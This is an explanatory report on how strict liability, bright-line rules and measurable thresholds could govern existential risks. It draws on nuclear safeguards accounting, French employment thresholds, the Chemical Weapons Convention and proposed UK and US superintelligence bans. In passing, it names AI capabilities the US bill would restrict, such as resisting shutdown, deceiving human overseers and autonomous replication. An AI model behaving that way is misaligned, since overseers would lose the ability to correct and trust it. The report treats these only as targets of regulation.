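# Strict liability, bright-line rules and measurable thresholds in existential-risk law: nuclear treaties, product liability and AI

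## Why an existential-risk rule must act before the harm

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Lawmakers and courts have little experience with dangers of that size. Most legal systems respond to harm after it happens. Someone gets hurt, a court decides who is responsible, and that person pays or goes to prison. That process requires survivors, so a rule against an existential risk has to apply before any harm has occurred, and perhaps in cases where none ever would.

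Lawyers and diplomats have three main tools for acting early. Strict liability makes a party legally responsible without proof of carelessness or intent. A bright-line rule specifies in advance which facts count as a breach, so an official needs little judgement to establish one. A threshold is a measured value at which a legal consequence begins. Nuclear arms treaties use bright lines and thresholds, and the law on nuclear accidents and defective products uses strict liability. Some lawyers, campaigners and legislators now propose applying all three to advanced AI.

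The term "existential risk" causes trouble in a statute because a jury and an expert witness could read it differently. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Llerena also cites work by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, who found that many experts keep the term for dangers to virtually everyone, while lay people apply it at lower death tolls.

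### A ban that comes into force too late

Suppose a parliament forbids companies to build "AI that could cause human extinction". A prosecutor has to prove that a particular system falls under the ban. The only proof that would end all argument is the extinction, and by then there is no prosecutor. Katalina Hernández, a lawyer by education who does independent legal research for AI safety projects, put this problem at the centre of *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition; people usually mean AI that matches or surpasses humans across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond that.)

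Her objection is strongest against a law that names the catastrophe itself. The word "could" in such a law weakens the objection somewhat, because a court can hear evidence on what a system is able to do even if the system never does it. But that evidence would consist of forecasts on which serious experts disagree, and a well-funded defendant will always find an expert to say that its model is safe. The ban would therefore be very hard to enforce before the harm occurs, even though its wording allows it.

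Two bills from September 2026 have this difficulty. The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, covers AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise or get around human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* A second Mondaq legal commentary, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, calls this a definition "by its outcomes". The US bill covers AI that either matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", according to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

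Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the sponsors describing a performance test narrower than the summary's, in which the AI must exceed humans across most domains. A model that equals people at many tasks but beats them at few would meet the summary's test but not the one quoted in the press.

Both bills supplement their outcome wording with other controls. The British one would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. The American one would restrict a list of capabilities, including resisting shutdown, deceiving human overseers and substantially speeding up AI research, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*. The article also raises the question of how to measure a dangerous capability before it does damage, which is the same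 drafting problem at an earlier stage.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

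### Hernández's argument

If the outcome cannot define the offence, Hernández wants the law to name and forbid its precursors, which are the materials, activities or capabilities that must exist before the catastrophe can happen. Her illustrative examples for AI are autonomous replication (a system copying itself onto other computers without help), the ability to gather resources at scale, and systematic deception. Her model is the nuclear treaties, which set numerical thresholds for fissile material, test yields and missile ranges rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity".

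The lines must also be precise, because the companies' lawyers will look for gaps in them. She argues from corporate tax, where multinationals avoid tax right up to the edge of illegal evasion and keep audited books to prove they stayed within the law. She estimates that they get away with maybe 80 percent of what the law meant to prevent, though this is an impression from practice and she cites no data for it. She calls satisfying a measure while defeating its purpose "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart. She fears that policymakers left to themselves will pick whatever is easiest to count, probably the computing power used in training, and that the industry will then Goodhart it.

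Crossing the line should then be enough for liability, whatever the company intended. The penalty also has to be severe, because a company that can weigh a fine against the profit from breaking the rule will treat the fine as a business cost. Hernández adds, in the discussion under the LessWrong copy of her essay, that data protection officers in Europe commonly reach this conclusion about their own field.

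She expects an AGI ban to carry weak penalties because Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, already bans certain systems in the style of product safety law. Companies may still develop the banned systems internally, and the sanction is mainly a fine. Her claim that enforcement waits until harm is measurable goes too far, because Article 5 forbids placing such systems on the market or using them, and for several of the listed practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, a regulator need not show that anyone was harmed. Her point about internal development is correct and matters more for an existential risk, since a sufficiently dangerous system might do its damage before any release.

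The American bill has the severity Hernández asks for, but it departs from her forecast because its prison terms depend on fault. Companies would face what its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that prison is for people who *recklessly* breach certain provisions, which means roughly that they knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway.

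Her account of the proposals she criticises also needed a correction. A commenter on LessWrong objected that most AGI bans already rely on limits on computing power or chips, citing a proposal to forbid anyone from owning more than eight top-end AI chips. Hernández replied that her claim was "probably too broad" and that she had in mind advocacy circles, where people often describe the target by its effects. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti does this in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems able to outcompete humanity and beyond any human's control. That description is reasonable for a campaign, but a legislator needs a more exact definition of what to prohibit.

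### Fault

"Strict liability" has two meanings, which the debate about AI often confuses. Both are easiest to understand by comparison with the ordinary rule, negligence, which makes someone liable only for taking less than reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while texting is negligent, but a sober, attentive driver who is going slowly and hits a cyclist swerving out from behind a van is not, and owes the cyclist nothing.

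Strict liability *for harm* is the duty to compensate damage one caused, however careful one was. Someone who keeps a tiger must compensate anyone it mauls, even if the cage was excellent. The money goes to the victim, the amount depends on the injury, and nothing is owed until an injury occurs. This liability can still change behaviour beforehand, because people expect to pay for the harm they cause. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who must pay for the people he hits and so has reason to skip needless trips and drive more slowly on the others.

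Strict liability *for a breach* penalizes someone for breaking a rule, even if they caused no harm and were not at fault. In many countries, a driver caught speeding must pay a fine even if the road was empty, nobody was hurt and the speedometer was faulty. The state collects the fine, and the legislature has usually set the amount long before the offence.

Hernández supports her case with examples of both liability for breach and liability for harm. Fines for poor data security, or for exporting restricted software without a licence, punish a breach. Her other example, European product liability, makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took all possible care, but only once the defect has injured someone. Hernández wants liability to "attach before catastrophe, not after", so a rule against extinction has to impose liability for breach. Liability for harm can help only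 by making companies afraid of having to pay, and they have no reason to fear that if no court would survive to order it.

### Lines and measurements

The opposite of a bright-line rule is a standard, such as "reasonable care", whose content is settled when a case is decided. A ban on selling alcohol to anyone under eighteen is a bright-line rule, and a shopkeeper needs only the buyer's birth date to apply it. "Drive with due care" is a standard, because nobody knows precisely what it required on a particular wet night until a judge has ruled.

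How precise a rule is and whether it requires fault are separate choices. A law against selling food "unfit to eat" sets a vague standard, but it can apply without fault, even when the shop had no way of knowing. A law that punishes only those who *knowingly* sell alcohol to a minor draws a bright line and still requires fault. Hernández wants a bright line and no fault requirement, and these two choices need separate justifications.

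Most thresholds measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the danger the law is meant to prevent. To prevent impaired driving, for example, police measure blood alcohol. Although some people drive badly below the legal limit and a few drive tolerably above it, the reading takes a minute and both sides can check it.

A proxy can be clearly defined and still target the wrong thing, as the former US ban on "assault weapons" shows. That law named models, features and magazine sizes. In the discussion under her essay, Hernández credited these definitions with making the ban legible in law, wherever one thinks the lines should have gone. Another participant thought the magazine limit made sense, since some attackers get stopped while reloading, but he argued that much of the list tracked whether a rifle looked military, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

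Thresholds can also be either limits or triggers. A limit, such as a speed limit, must not be crossed. A trigger may be crossed, but doing so creates duties. For example, a traveller may bring 10,000 euros in cash into the European Union but must declare it. A trigger can be set low enough to catch many harmless cases because it requires only some paperwork in each case, whereas a limit set at the same level would forbid them all.

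One number can serve as both a limit and a trigger. The American bill defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations (individual arithmetical steps). This number is a limit during the bill's proposed pause, when nobody may train such a system. It becomes a trigger once a new federal department has its rules in place, because such a system then needs approval before release.

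Triggers can also fail when their wording is vague. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. LawAI thinks the uncertainty may be part of the reason but cannot show that it was.

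### Errors that nobody can correct

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the pseudonymous writer TsviBT points out that criminal law works despite its many vague terms. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe, yet courts regularly decide it. Deciding whether someone is "trying to build AGI" may be no harder.

Hernández has two replies. First, murder carries prison, so few people test the edge of the definition, whereas she expects an AGI ban to carry fines. Second, when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic for those involved, but society carries on. Society can also correct such mistakes and learn from them, but only after they happen. Appeal courts reverse judgments, governments pay compensation, parliaments amend statutes, and a vague standard grows clearer with each case.

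Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each owe the same tax and each has a one-in-ten chance of finding a way around it. On average, the treasury loses about a tenth of the revenue, and it can close the gap the next year. If the same companies had the same odds of evading a ban on a system that could end humanity, the chance that all ten would comply is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, which leaves roughly a 65 percent chance of at least one evasion. This assumes that the companies act independently, which they would not if they shared legal advice, and not every evasion would end in disaster. Still, the tax can work despite some evasion, while a single evasion of the ban could be enough to end humanity.

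Precise rules are not always best. A commenter who works in Tokyo described Japan's tax authority as deliberately vague: it publishes guidance, declines to be bound by it when a company exploits a loophole in bad faith, and decides for itself when a breach of the law's spirit counts as a breach of the law. Companies are more cautious when they don't know exactly where the limit is. Hernández doubted that this would work without strict liability, and worried that companies would move dangerous projects abroad. The approach would also be harder to apply to AI, because an authority would have to reach its judgement before the system was finished, whereas a tax office can still collect the money if it spots a scheme three years late.

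TsviBT makes a more modest case for a vague ban, arguing that even an evadable one would slow researchers down because they want to publish and to feel that their society approves of their work. That seems plausible for individuals, but less so for a company with billions invested and a legal department.

Others in the discussion would draw the line early and too wide, then narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for a perfect definition uses up the time in which a law could still help. One reader proposed banning any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more than 10^25 training operations, or an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The reader granted that these figures might be far too strict, or too lax if better methods let someone train a superintelligence on a desktop computer. Another suggested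 reversing the burden of proof, so that everything counts as AGI unless its maker can show it is incapable. A critic objected that the same reasoning would make a glass of tap water a nuclear weapon until someone proved otherwise.

The commenter who criticised the assault-weapons ban doubted that drafting matters much. He argued that great powers limit the spread of nuclear weapons with sanctions and air strikes, and that legal wording has little to do with it. Hernández countered with the example of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. People who worked on it told her that successive drafts grew weaker after feedback from the companies expected to sign. Political will may get a law passed, but companies will then tell their lawyers to find a way around its text.

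She borrows her tools from fields that have long used them. Diplomats and legislators applied them to things such as plutonium, which an inspector can weigh, and appliances, whose injured buyers can sue. Which of the tools depend on features of nuclear material or consumer products that AI lacks?

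## How a numerical line works and what it costs

Lawmakers must settle several things besides the number itself before a threshold is of any use. Under French employment law, for example, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties in staff consultation, profit sharing and accounting (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*).

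The law measures the workforce in employees, so it needs a rule for counting them. Two people on half-time contracts could count as one employee or two. The rule could include or exclude agency workers, and it could use the number on a fixed day or the average over a year. A ski resort might have well over 50 employees in February and well under 50 in June.

Someone also has to do the measuring. An inspector could count employees, or officials could rely on the number in the company's tax return. Because no method is exact, many numerical rules include an error allowance. German police, for example, subtract 3 km/h from speed readings below 100 km/h before they fine anyone. This protects drivers from slightly faulty cameras, but regular speeders also know that they won't be fined for a reading of 53 in a 50 zone.

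The law must then attach a consequence to the number. The French threshold is a trigger, since a company may hire a fiftieth person but has more duties once it does. Finally, someone needs the power to change the number. If only parliament has that power, the number may stay out of date for years. A minister can act faster, but companies then have a single person to lobby.

### When a rule is worth writing

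This drafting is expensive, and the law professor Louis Kaplow asked when it is worthwhile. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the judge who later assesses what they did.

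The cheaper choice therefore depends on how often people will use the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 2 million euros more to write than a standard, because officials have to study the activity first, but saves 1,000 euros in legal advice and court time whenever someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 2,000 applications. Checking the law before acting counts as an application, so a rule can pay for itself without any court cases. The situations it covers also need to be similar, because otherwise the drafters must study many that will each come up once or never.

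By this reasoning, a standard seems to suit a rare and novel danger. There may be only a few dozen relevant projects in the world, all different, and it is hard to study a harm that nobody has seen.

But Kaplow also gives a reason to favour rules. People are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. If a clear rule reduced the chance of a 100-billion-euro disaster by one in ten thousand, it would be worth 10 million euros, or five times the extra drafting cost in the example. The benefit would be far greater for an extinction, after which no court could decide what a standard required.

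This argument assumes that the drafters know roughly where the danger lies. If they don't, a precise rule will clearly direct people to do the wrong thing. An official can avoid this problem by judging each project individually before it starts, as medicines regulators do with new drugs. The official can consider facts that no drafter foresaw, and the decision still comes before the harm. Individual review is expensive per case, but that matters less when there are only a few dozen cases.

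*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A drafter can add as many exceptions to a rule as the subject needs, and a judge applying a standard may consider only one or two facts. Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, whereas a judge can fit a standard to the facts, but many of these errors occur because the particular rule is too crude.

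### Moving the line

A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. Most numerical lines are both. As an invented example, consider 100 projects, of which 5 are dangerous, and a law that applies to every project above a certain size.

| Position of the line | Dangerous projects above it (of 5) | Harmless projects above it (of 95) | Dangerous share of all projects above it |
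|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Middle | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Low | 5 | 45 | 10% |

The middle line catches four of the five dangerous projects, along with 20 harmless ones. Lowering it catches the fifth, but also 25 more harmless projects. That is worth doing if the expected harm from one missed project is more than 25 times the harm of burdening a harmless one. If the line is a trigger and the burden is a week of paperwork, lowering it is an easy choice. If the line is a limit, 25 more harmless projects have to stop, and some of them might have produced useful medicines.

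When the possible harm is extinction, this calculation seems to justify almost any line, including one that forbids all 100 projects. In practice, a line that low will lose political support. It also makes officials less attentive, because nine out of ten projects they investigate are harmless.

The table also assumes that nobody reacts to the line. Suppose instead that projects slightly above the middle line can get below it with little effort, and that three of the four dangerous ones and 12 of the 20 harmless ones do. The line now catches one dangerous project and eight harmless ones, and four dangerous projects escape. A minister could easily present the law as a success, because the number of projects above the line has fallen from 24 to 9.

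The law has succeeded only if getting below the line made the projects safer. A driver who slows from 60 km/h to 50 is less dangerous. But where size is a loose proxy for danger, a project that shrinks by 2 percent is about as dangerous as before. This is the worry about limits on the computing power used to train AI. If the line is lowered, projects may just cluster below the new one. A lower line helps when staying under it would force a project to give up whatever made it dangerous.

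### The companies with 49 employees

Economists call a crowd of firms just below a threshold "bunching", and the French threshold of 50 employees has produced one of the best-known examples. The Institut des politiques publiques (IPP), a French research institute, reports in *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* that far more French companies declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu note in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that the number of companies drops above 49 employees and stays lower.

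Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate the cost of the 50-employee duties. They combined data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 with a standard economic model in which more talented managers run larger companies. Without the law, the number of companies in the model would fall smoothly as size increases. A manager whose company would naturally have 55 employees has to compare the profit lost by stopping at 49 with the cost of the extra duties. The more companies stop at 49, the more expensive the duties must be.

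They concluded that the duties cost companies the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. In their main calculation, which assumes that French wages cannot fully adjust downwards, the loss to society was 3.4 percent of GDP. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent.

It also depends on companies telling the truth. Askenazy and colleagues found that a significant proportion of companies deliberately declare fewer employees than they have. Whether a company fulfils its duties on staff consultation and profit sharing seems to depend on the number it declares, whatever its actual workforce. A company with 53 employees could declare 49 and avoid these duties. An estimate based on declared numbers would count such a company as having held back its growth, when it has only misreported its size. IPP therefore advises caution about studies that assume full compliance, and calls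 for more direct checks.

The remedy depends on the kind of bunching. Inspectors who count employees can stop false declarations, but they can't stop a company from actually limiting itself to 49 employees. The French evidence supports the general concern that people cluster just below a threshold, but it does not show how many of the companies changed anything except their paperwork.

### Rules against avoiding the rules

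A French company might also try to stay under 50 employees by splitting itself in two. French courts can treat legally separate companies as one "economic and social unit" if the same people run them and their staff effectively work as one community. The companies must then set up a joint staff council. The threshold stays precise, but a judge may disregard a company structure that would defeat it.

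Tax law has a broader version, the general anti-avoidance rule. It keeps the detailed tax rules in force but lets the tax authority disregard an arrangement that exploits those rules in a way that defeats their purpose. Britain has had one since 2013. The tax authority there has to show that the arrangement was abusive, and it must first ask an independent panel for an opinion.

The Tokyo commenter on Hernández's essay who praised Japan's vague approach to tax wanted an AI authority to go further than this. It would listen sympathetically to companies that had trouble understanding the rules and be ruthless with any that defeated the purpose of a ban. He conceded that so much discretion could lead to corruption and instability, but thought Japan avoided both because its tax officials are highly professional and publish answers to questions from company lawyers. He also pointed out that English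 courts developed equity, a body of more flexible principles, because people in the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries had relied too much on rigid law.

His case depends on the quality of the institution. A Japanese company can draw on decades of published answers and established practice to know roughly what to expect. An AI authority would start without these, and it would compete for staff with the companies it supervised.

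### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons worldwide, shows how a deliberately broad definition can work in arms control. Under the definition in the United Nations negotiating text, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes". Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. Lewik's copy of the same article defines a "toxic chemical" as any chemical that can cause death or other harm through its action on life processes.

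The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but a chemical can be illegal without being on them. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the lists and can legally be used to treat water, but a bomb filled with it is illegal.

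The general purpose criterion covers new poisons before the lists name them. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which the member states did not add to the lists until an amendment took effect in 2020. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, a government could have made Novichok legally until then.

Purpose is hard to prove, so in practice the ban depends heavily on the condition about types and quantities. A laboratory might need a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but it can't plausibly need several tonnes. Inspectors then use the lists to decide where to look. For example, a government must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on the third list. The treaty combines a vague ban with precise triggers for reporting, so a company that stays just under 30 tonnes avoids some paperwork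 but still may not make weapons.

One of Hernández's critics suggested a similar structure for superintelligence, with a long list of forbidden activities and a warning that any new method is forbidden too. She expected companies to water down the warning or find a way around it. The chemical treaty weakens her objection a little, because governments did agree to a catch-all there. But a ban on a purpose works best against people who want the harmful result, and a company that accidentally builds a dangerous system while trying to make a better office assistant has no forbidden purpose.

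### Fair warning

The main argument against vagueness is that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before the state punishes them. Many constitutions and human rights treaties protect this principle in criminal cases, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand.

An unclear line may also lead a cautious company to drop harmless work to stay well away from it, while a reckless one gambles that the authority will lose in court. Companies can game standards too. If "reasonable" care depends on what precautions cost, a company has a reason to exaggerate its costs because the judge doesn't know them.

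These objections become stronger when the penalty is heavy and does not depend on fault. Under a fault-based law, someone who breaks a vague rule can argue that they made an honest mistake. Strict liability removes that defence, so the state would be punishing people for crossing a line they had no way to see. Anyone who wants severe penalties without proof of fault, as Hernández does, therefore has to accept precise lines. A vague anti-avoidance clause can still work alongside precise lines if breaching it leads to something milder, such as an order to stop and apply for approval.

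### A precise line around the wrong features

Precision doesn't help if the law measures the wrong thing, which was the complaint about the 1994 US assault-weapons ban. Among other weapons, the law covered semi-automatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a list that included a pistol grip and a bayonet mount. Like firms that bunch just below a numerical threshold, manufacturers removed some of the features and went on selling otherwise similar rifles.

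The critic in the discussion under Hernández's essay thought that much of the list tracked a military look and that the ban had largely failed to reduce gun violence. He noted that military-style rifles later became popular. This is one gun owner's opinion, and establishing the law's effect on deaths would require separate evidence. His complaint about the list does show why moving a line isn't always enough. Lowering the required number of features from two to one would catch more rifles, but it wouldn't make a bayonet mount a better measure of danger.

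### Starting too wide

Lawmakers who don't yet know where to draw the line could deliberately start with one that covers too much and narrow it later. The commenter who recommended this approach thought that waiting could make regulation politically harder, because the industry's lobby may grow stronger in the meantime. But he accepted that precise rules based on mature knowledge are generally easier to pass.

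The advice makes sense when one kind of error is permanent. A wide line also gives developers a reason to produce evidence, since they have to show why a project is safe to get an exemption.

The weak point of a numerical line is that lobbying may get it narrowed, whatever the research shows. Every company above the line benefits from narrowing it and can pay people to argue for that, whereas each member of the public gains only a little safety from keeping it wide, and the public rarely organises. A legislature can reduce this risk by stating in advance what evidence would justify a change and who must assess it. An expiry date is a poorer safeguard, because it removes the line if legislators fail to agree. The US assault-weapons ban had an expiry date and lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

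## Quantity limits on nuclear material

Every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both materials are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh them. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a factory has to separate it chemically from the used fuel. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. To enrich uranium, a country has to raise that share, usually with thousands of centrifuges.

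Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty sets no numerical limit on how much plutonium or uranium a country may hold. The best-known figures come from the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), which defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Below 20 percent, the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb.

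These figures are inspection goals, though people often mistake them for legal limits. At each plant, inspectors aim to do enough checking to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity. A country may legally hold far more than that. Japan keeps roughly 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, about a thousand significant quantities, and inspectors check it regularly. Countries must also generally account for amounts much smaller than 8 kg, and a government that diverts material to a bomb, or hides it from inspectors, breaks the rules whatever the amount. Hernández's comparison with nuclear treaties therefore needs some care, because the most famous nuclear threshold does not itself prohibit anything.

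*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a significant quantity is more than the minimum needed for a bomb, though it is often described as that minimum. The figure includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, and a skilled designer needs less.

Inspection frequency depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, such as oxides, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235. These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

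The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary turned these estimates into deadlines for detecting a sudden diversion: one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for the rest. The agency could take longer in countries where it had found no sign of hidden nuclear material. Even with the one-month deadline, a government that started with metal could finish the weapon parts a few weeks before the agency was due to detect the diversion.

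### Is 8 kg too much?

An advisory group gave the IAEA these figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The best-known criticism of them came from Cochran and Paine, two researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Their 1995 paper, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called on the IAEA to cut the figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

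They pointed out that the Nagasaki bomb contained only 6.1 kg of plutonium and that by 1951 American designers were testing weapons with far less. Much of the relevant knowledge had since become public. They thought the threshold should be well below the amount needed for one bomb, since a government could take a little from each of several plants. They also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, because a bomb-maker can recover much of the lost material.

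The IAEA hardly disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states set the benchmarks. He said the agency's inspection budget, then $68 million a year, could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller losses. In a formal reply to Cochran and Paine, the head of the safeguards department wrote that repeated reviews had considered the masses involved, the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspection, and had not found enough reason for a change. He also wrote that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, including one of 7 kg.

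Others objected more strongly. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with the smaller amounts, and an executive at a company that separated plutonium suspected that the real aim was to shut down her industry. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, took a middle position and suggested 4 kg or somewhat less.

Thirty years later, the values are the same. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspecting about twice as often, which an underfunded agency could not easily afford. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own purposes, but it makes different assumptions about who might want the material. Cochran and Paine made the stronger technical argument. But a lower number would help only if inspectors could detect a loss that small, and at a large plant they struggle to detect even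 8 kg.

### Accounting for plutonium

Inspectors begin with bookkeeping. They add the plutonium a plant received during a period to what it had at the start, then subtract what it shipped out and what it has left. The remainder is the "material unaccounted for":

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finishes with 540 kg. That leaves 500 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 540 = 10 kg unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity.

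At a store of sealed fuel rods, any result other than zero would need investigating, because inspectors can count the rods. This plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder. Some of it sticks to the pipes and every measurement is slightly wrong, so the result is almost never zero. It can even be negative, which means that the measured amount of plutonium is larger than the recorded amount.

For plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent. The planned output of Japan's Rokkasho plant is roughly 8,000 kg a year, so the uncertainty would be about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 10 kg in the example is well within this normal error.

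The 1 percent is a standard deviation, so one can calculate what the accounts could detect by themselves. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years without theft, the usual maximum in the 2001 glossary. They raise the alarm when the missing amount exceeds 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. If the operator steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to about 6. It reaches 90 percent only if the operator steals about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

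One response is to balance the accounts more often. If the plant runs for 50 weeks a year and the inspectors calculate a balance every week, each balance covers 160 kg and has an uncertainty of 1.6 kg. A sudden theft of 8 kg would then be five standard deviations and very hard to miss. The IAEA calls such frequent balancing near-real-time accountancy. It is less precise in practice than in this example, because the operator can't empty the pipes every week and has to estimate some of what is in them.

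Theft is also harder to detect when it is spread over time. Someone who takes 0.16 kg a week has 8 kg after a year, and each week's loss is only a tenth of that week's measurement uncertainty. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, because many cancel out and the uncertainty for the year falls to about 11 kg. But if a scale always reads 1 percent too high, its errors accumulate and the uncertainty for the year goes back to 80 kg.

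Cochran and Paine gave an example of how such errors accumulate at a smaller plant that turns 700 kg of plutonium into fuel each year. About 15 kg a year gets stuck in the equipment, and the operator can measure this only to within 10 percent. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year and reaches 7.5 kg after five years, nearly a significant quantity. With a threshold of 1 kg, the inspectors would have to stop the plant and clean it out within the first year. This would make theft harder to hide, but it would seriously burden an honest operator.

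Inspectors therefore add physical controls, which the IAEA calls containment and surveillance. They seal containers, put cameras in storage halls and restrict the routes by which material could leave. A broken seal can reveal tampering without anyone weighing the material, so these controls do not depend on the 1 percent figure. But Cochran and Paine warned that the controls could not guarantee detection of a theft that the plant's own operators had carefully planned.

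None of this detects a plant that the government never declared. After inspectors discovered secret nuclear work in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement countries can sign to give it more information and wider access. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust, which can contain traces of uranium long after the rest has been removed. These traces later became central to the case against Iran.

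### What an enrichment level measures

Inspectors treat uranium as material that someone could use directly in a bomb once it is enriched to 20 percent uranium-235. At that level, the significant quantity falls from 75 kg of uranium-235 to 25 kg, and the 2001 deadline for detection falls from a year to a month. In this report's terms, the 20 percent line is a trigger for closer inspection, and a reasonable one, because a bomb made from uranium below about 20 percent would be impractically large. But most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade, about 90 percent, is done before it reaches 20 percent.

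Engineers measure that work in separative work units (SWU). They use a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. Enrichment splits the feed, which is the uranium going in, into an enriched product and depleted leftovers called tailings. The work required is

*work = P × V(product) + T × V(tailings) − F × V(feed)*

where P, T and F are the three masses in kilograms. Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 percent and the tailings contain 0.3 percent. One kilogram of 90 percent uranium then takes about 218 kg of feed and leaves 217 kg of tailings. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tailings and 4.869 for the feed, and the work comes to about 193 SWU.

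By the same formula, producing 1 kg of 60 percent uranium takes about 125 SWU. Making 1 kg of 90 percent uranium requires 1.5 kg of this material, if the final step also leaves tailings of 0.3 percent. Producing that 1.5 kg takes about 188 SWU, roughly 98 percent of the 193 SWU needed for 1 kg of 90 percent uranium.

| Enrichment of the starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
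|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 124 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
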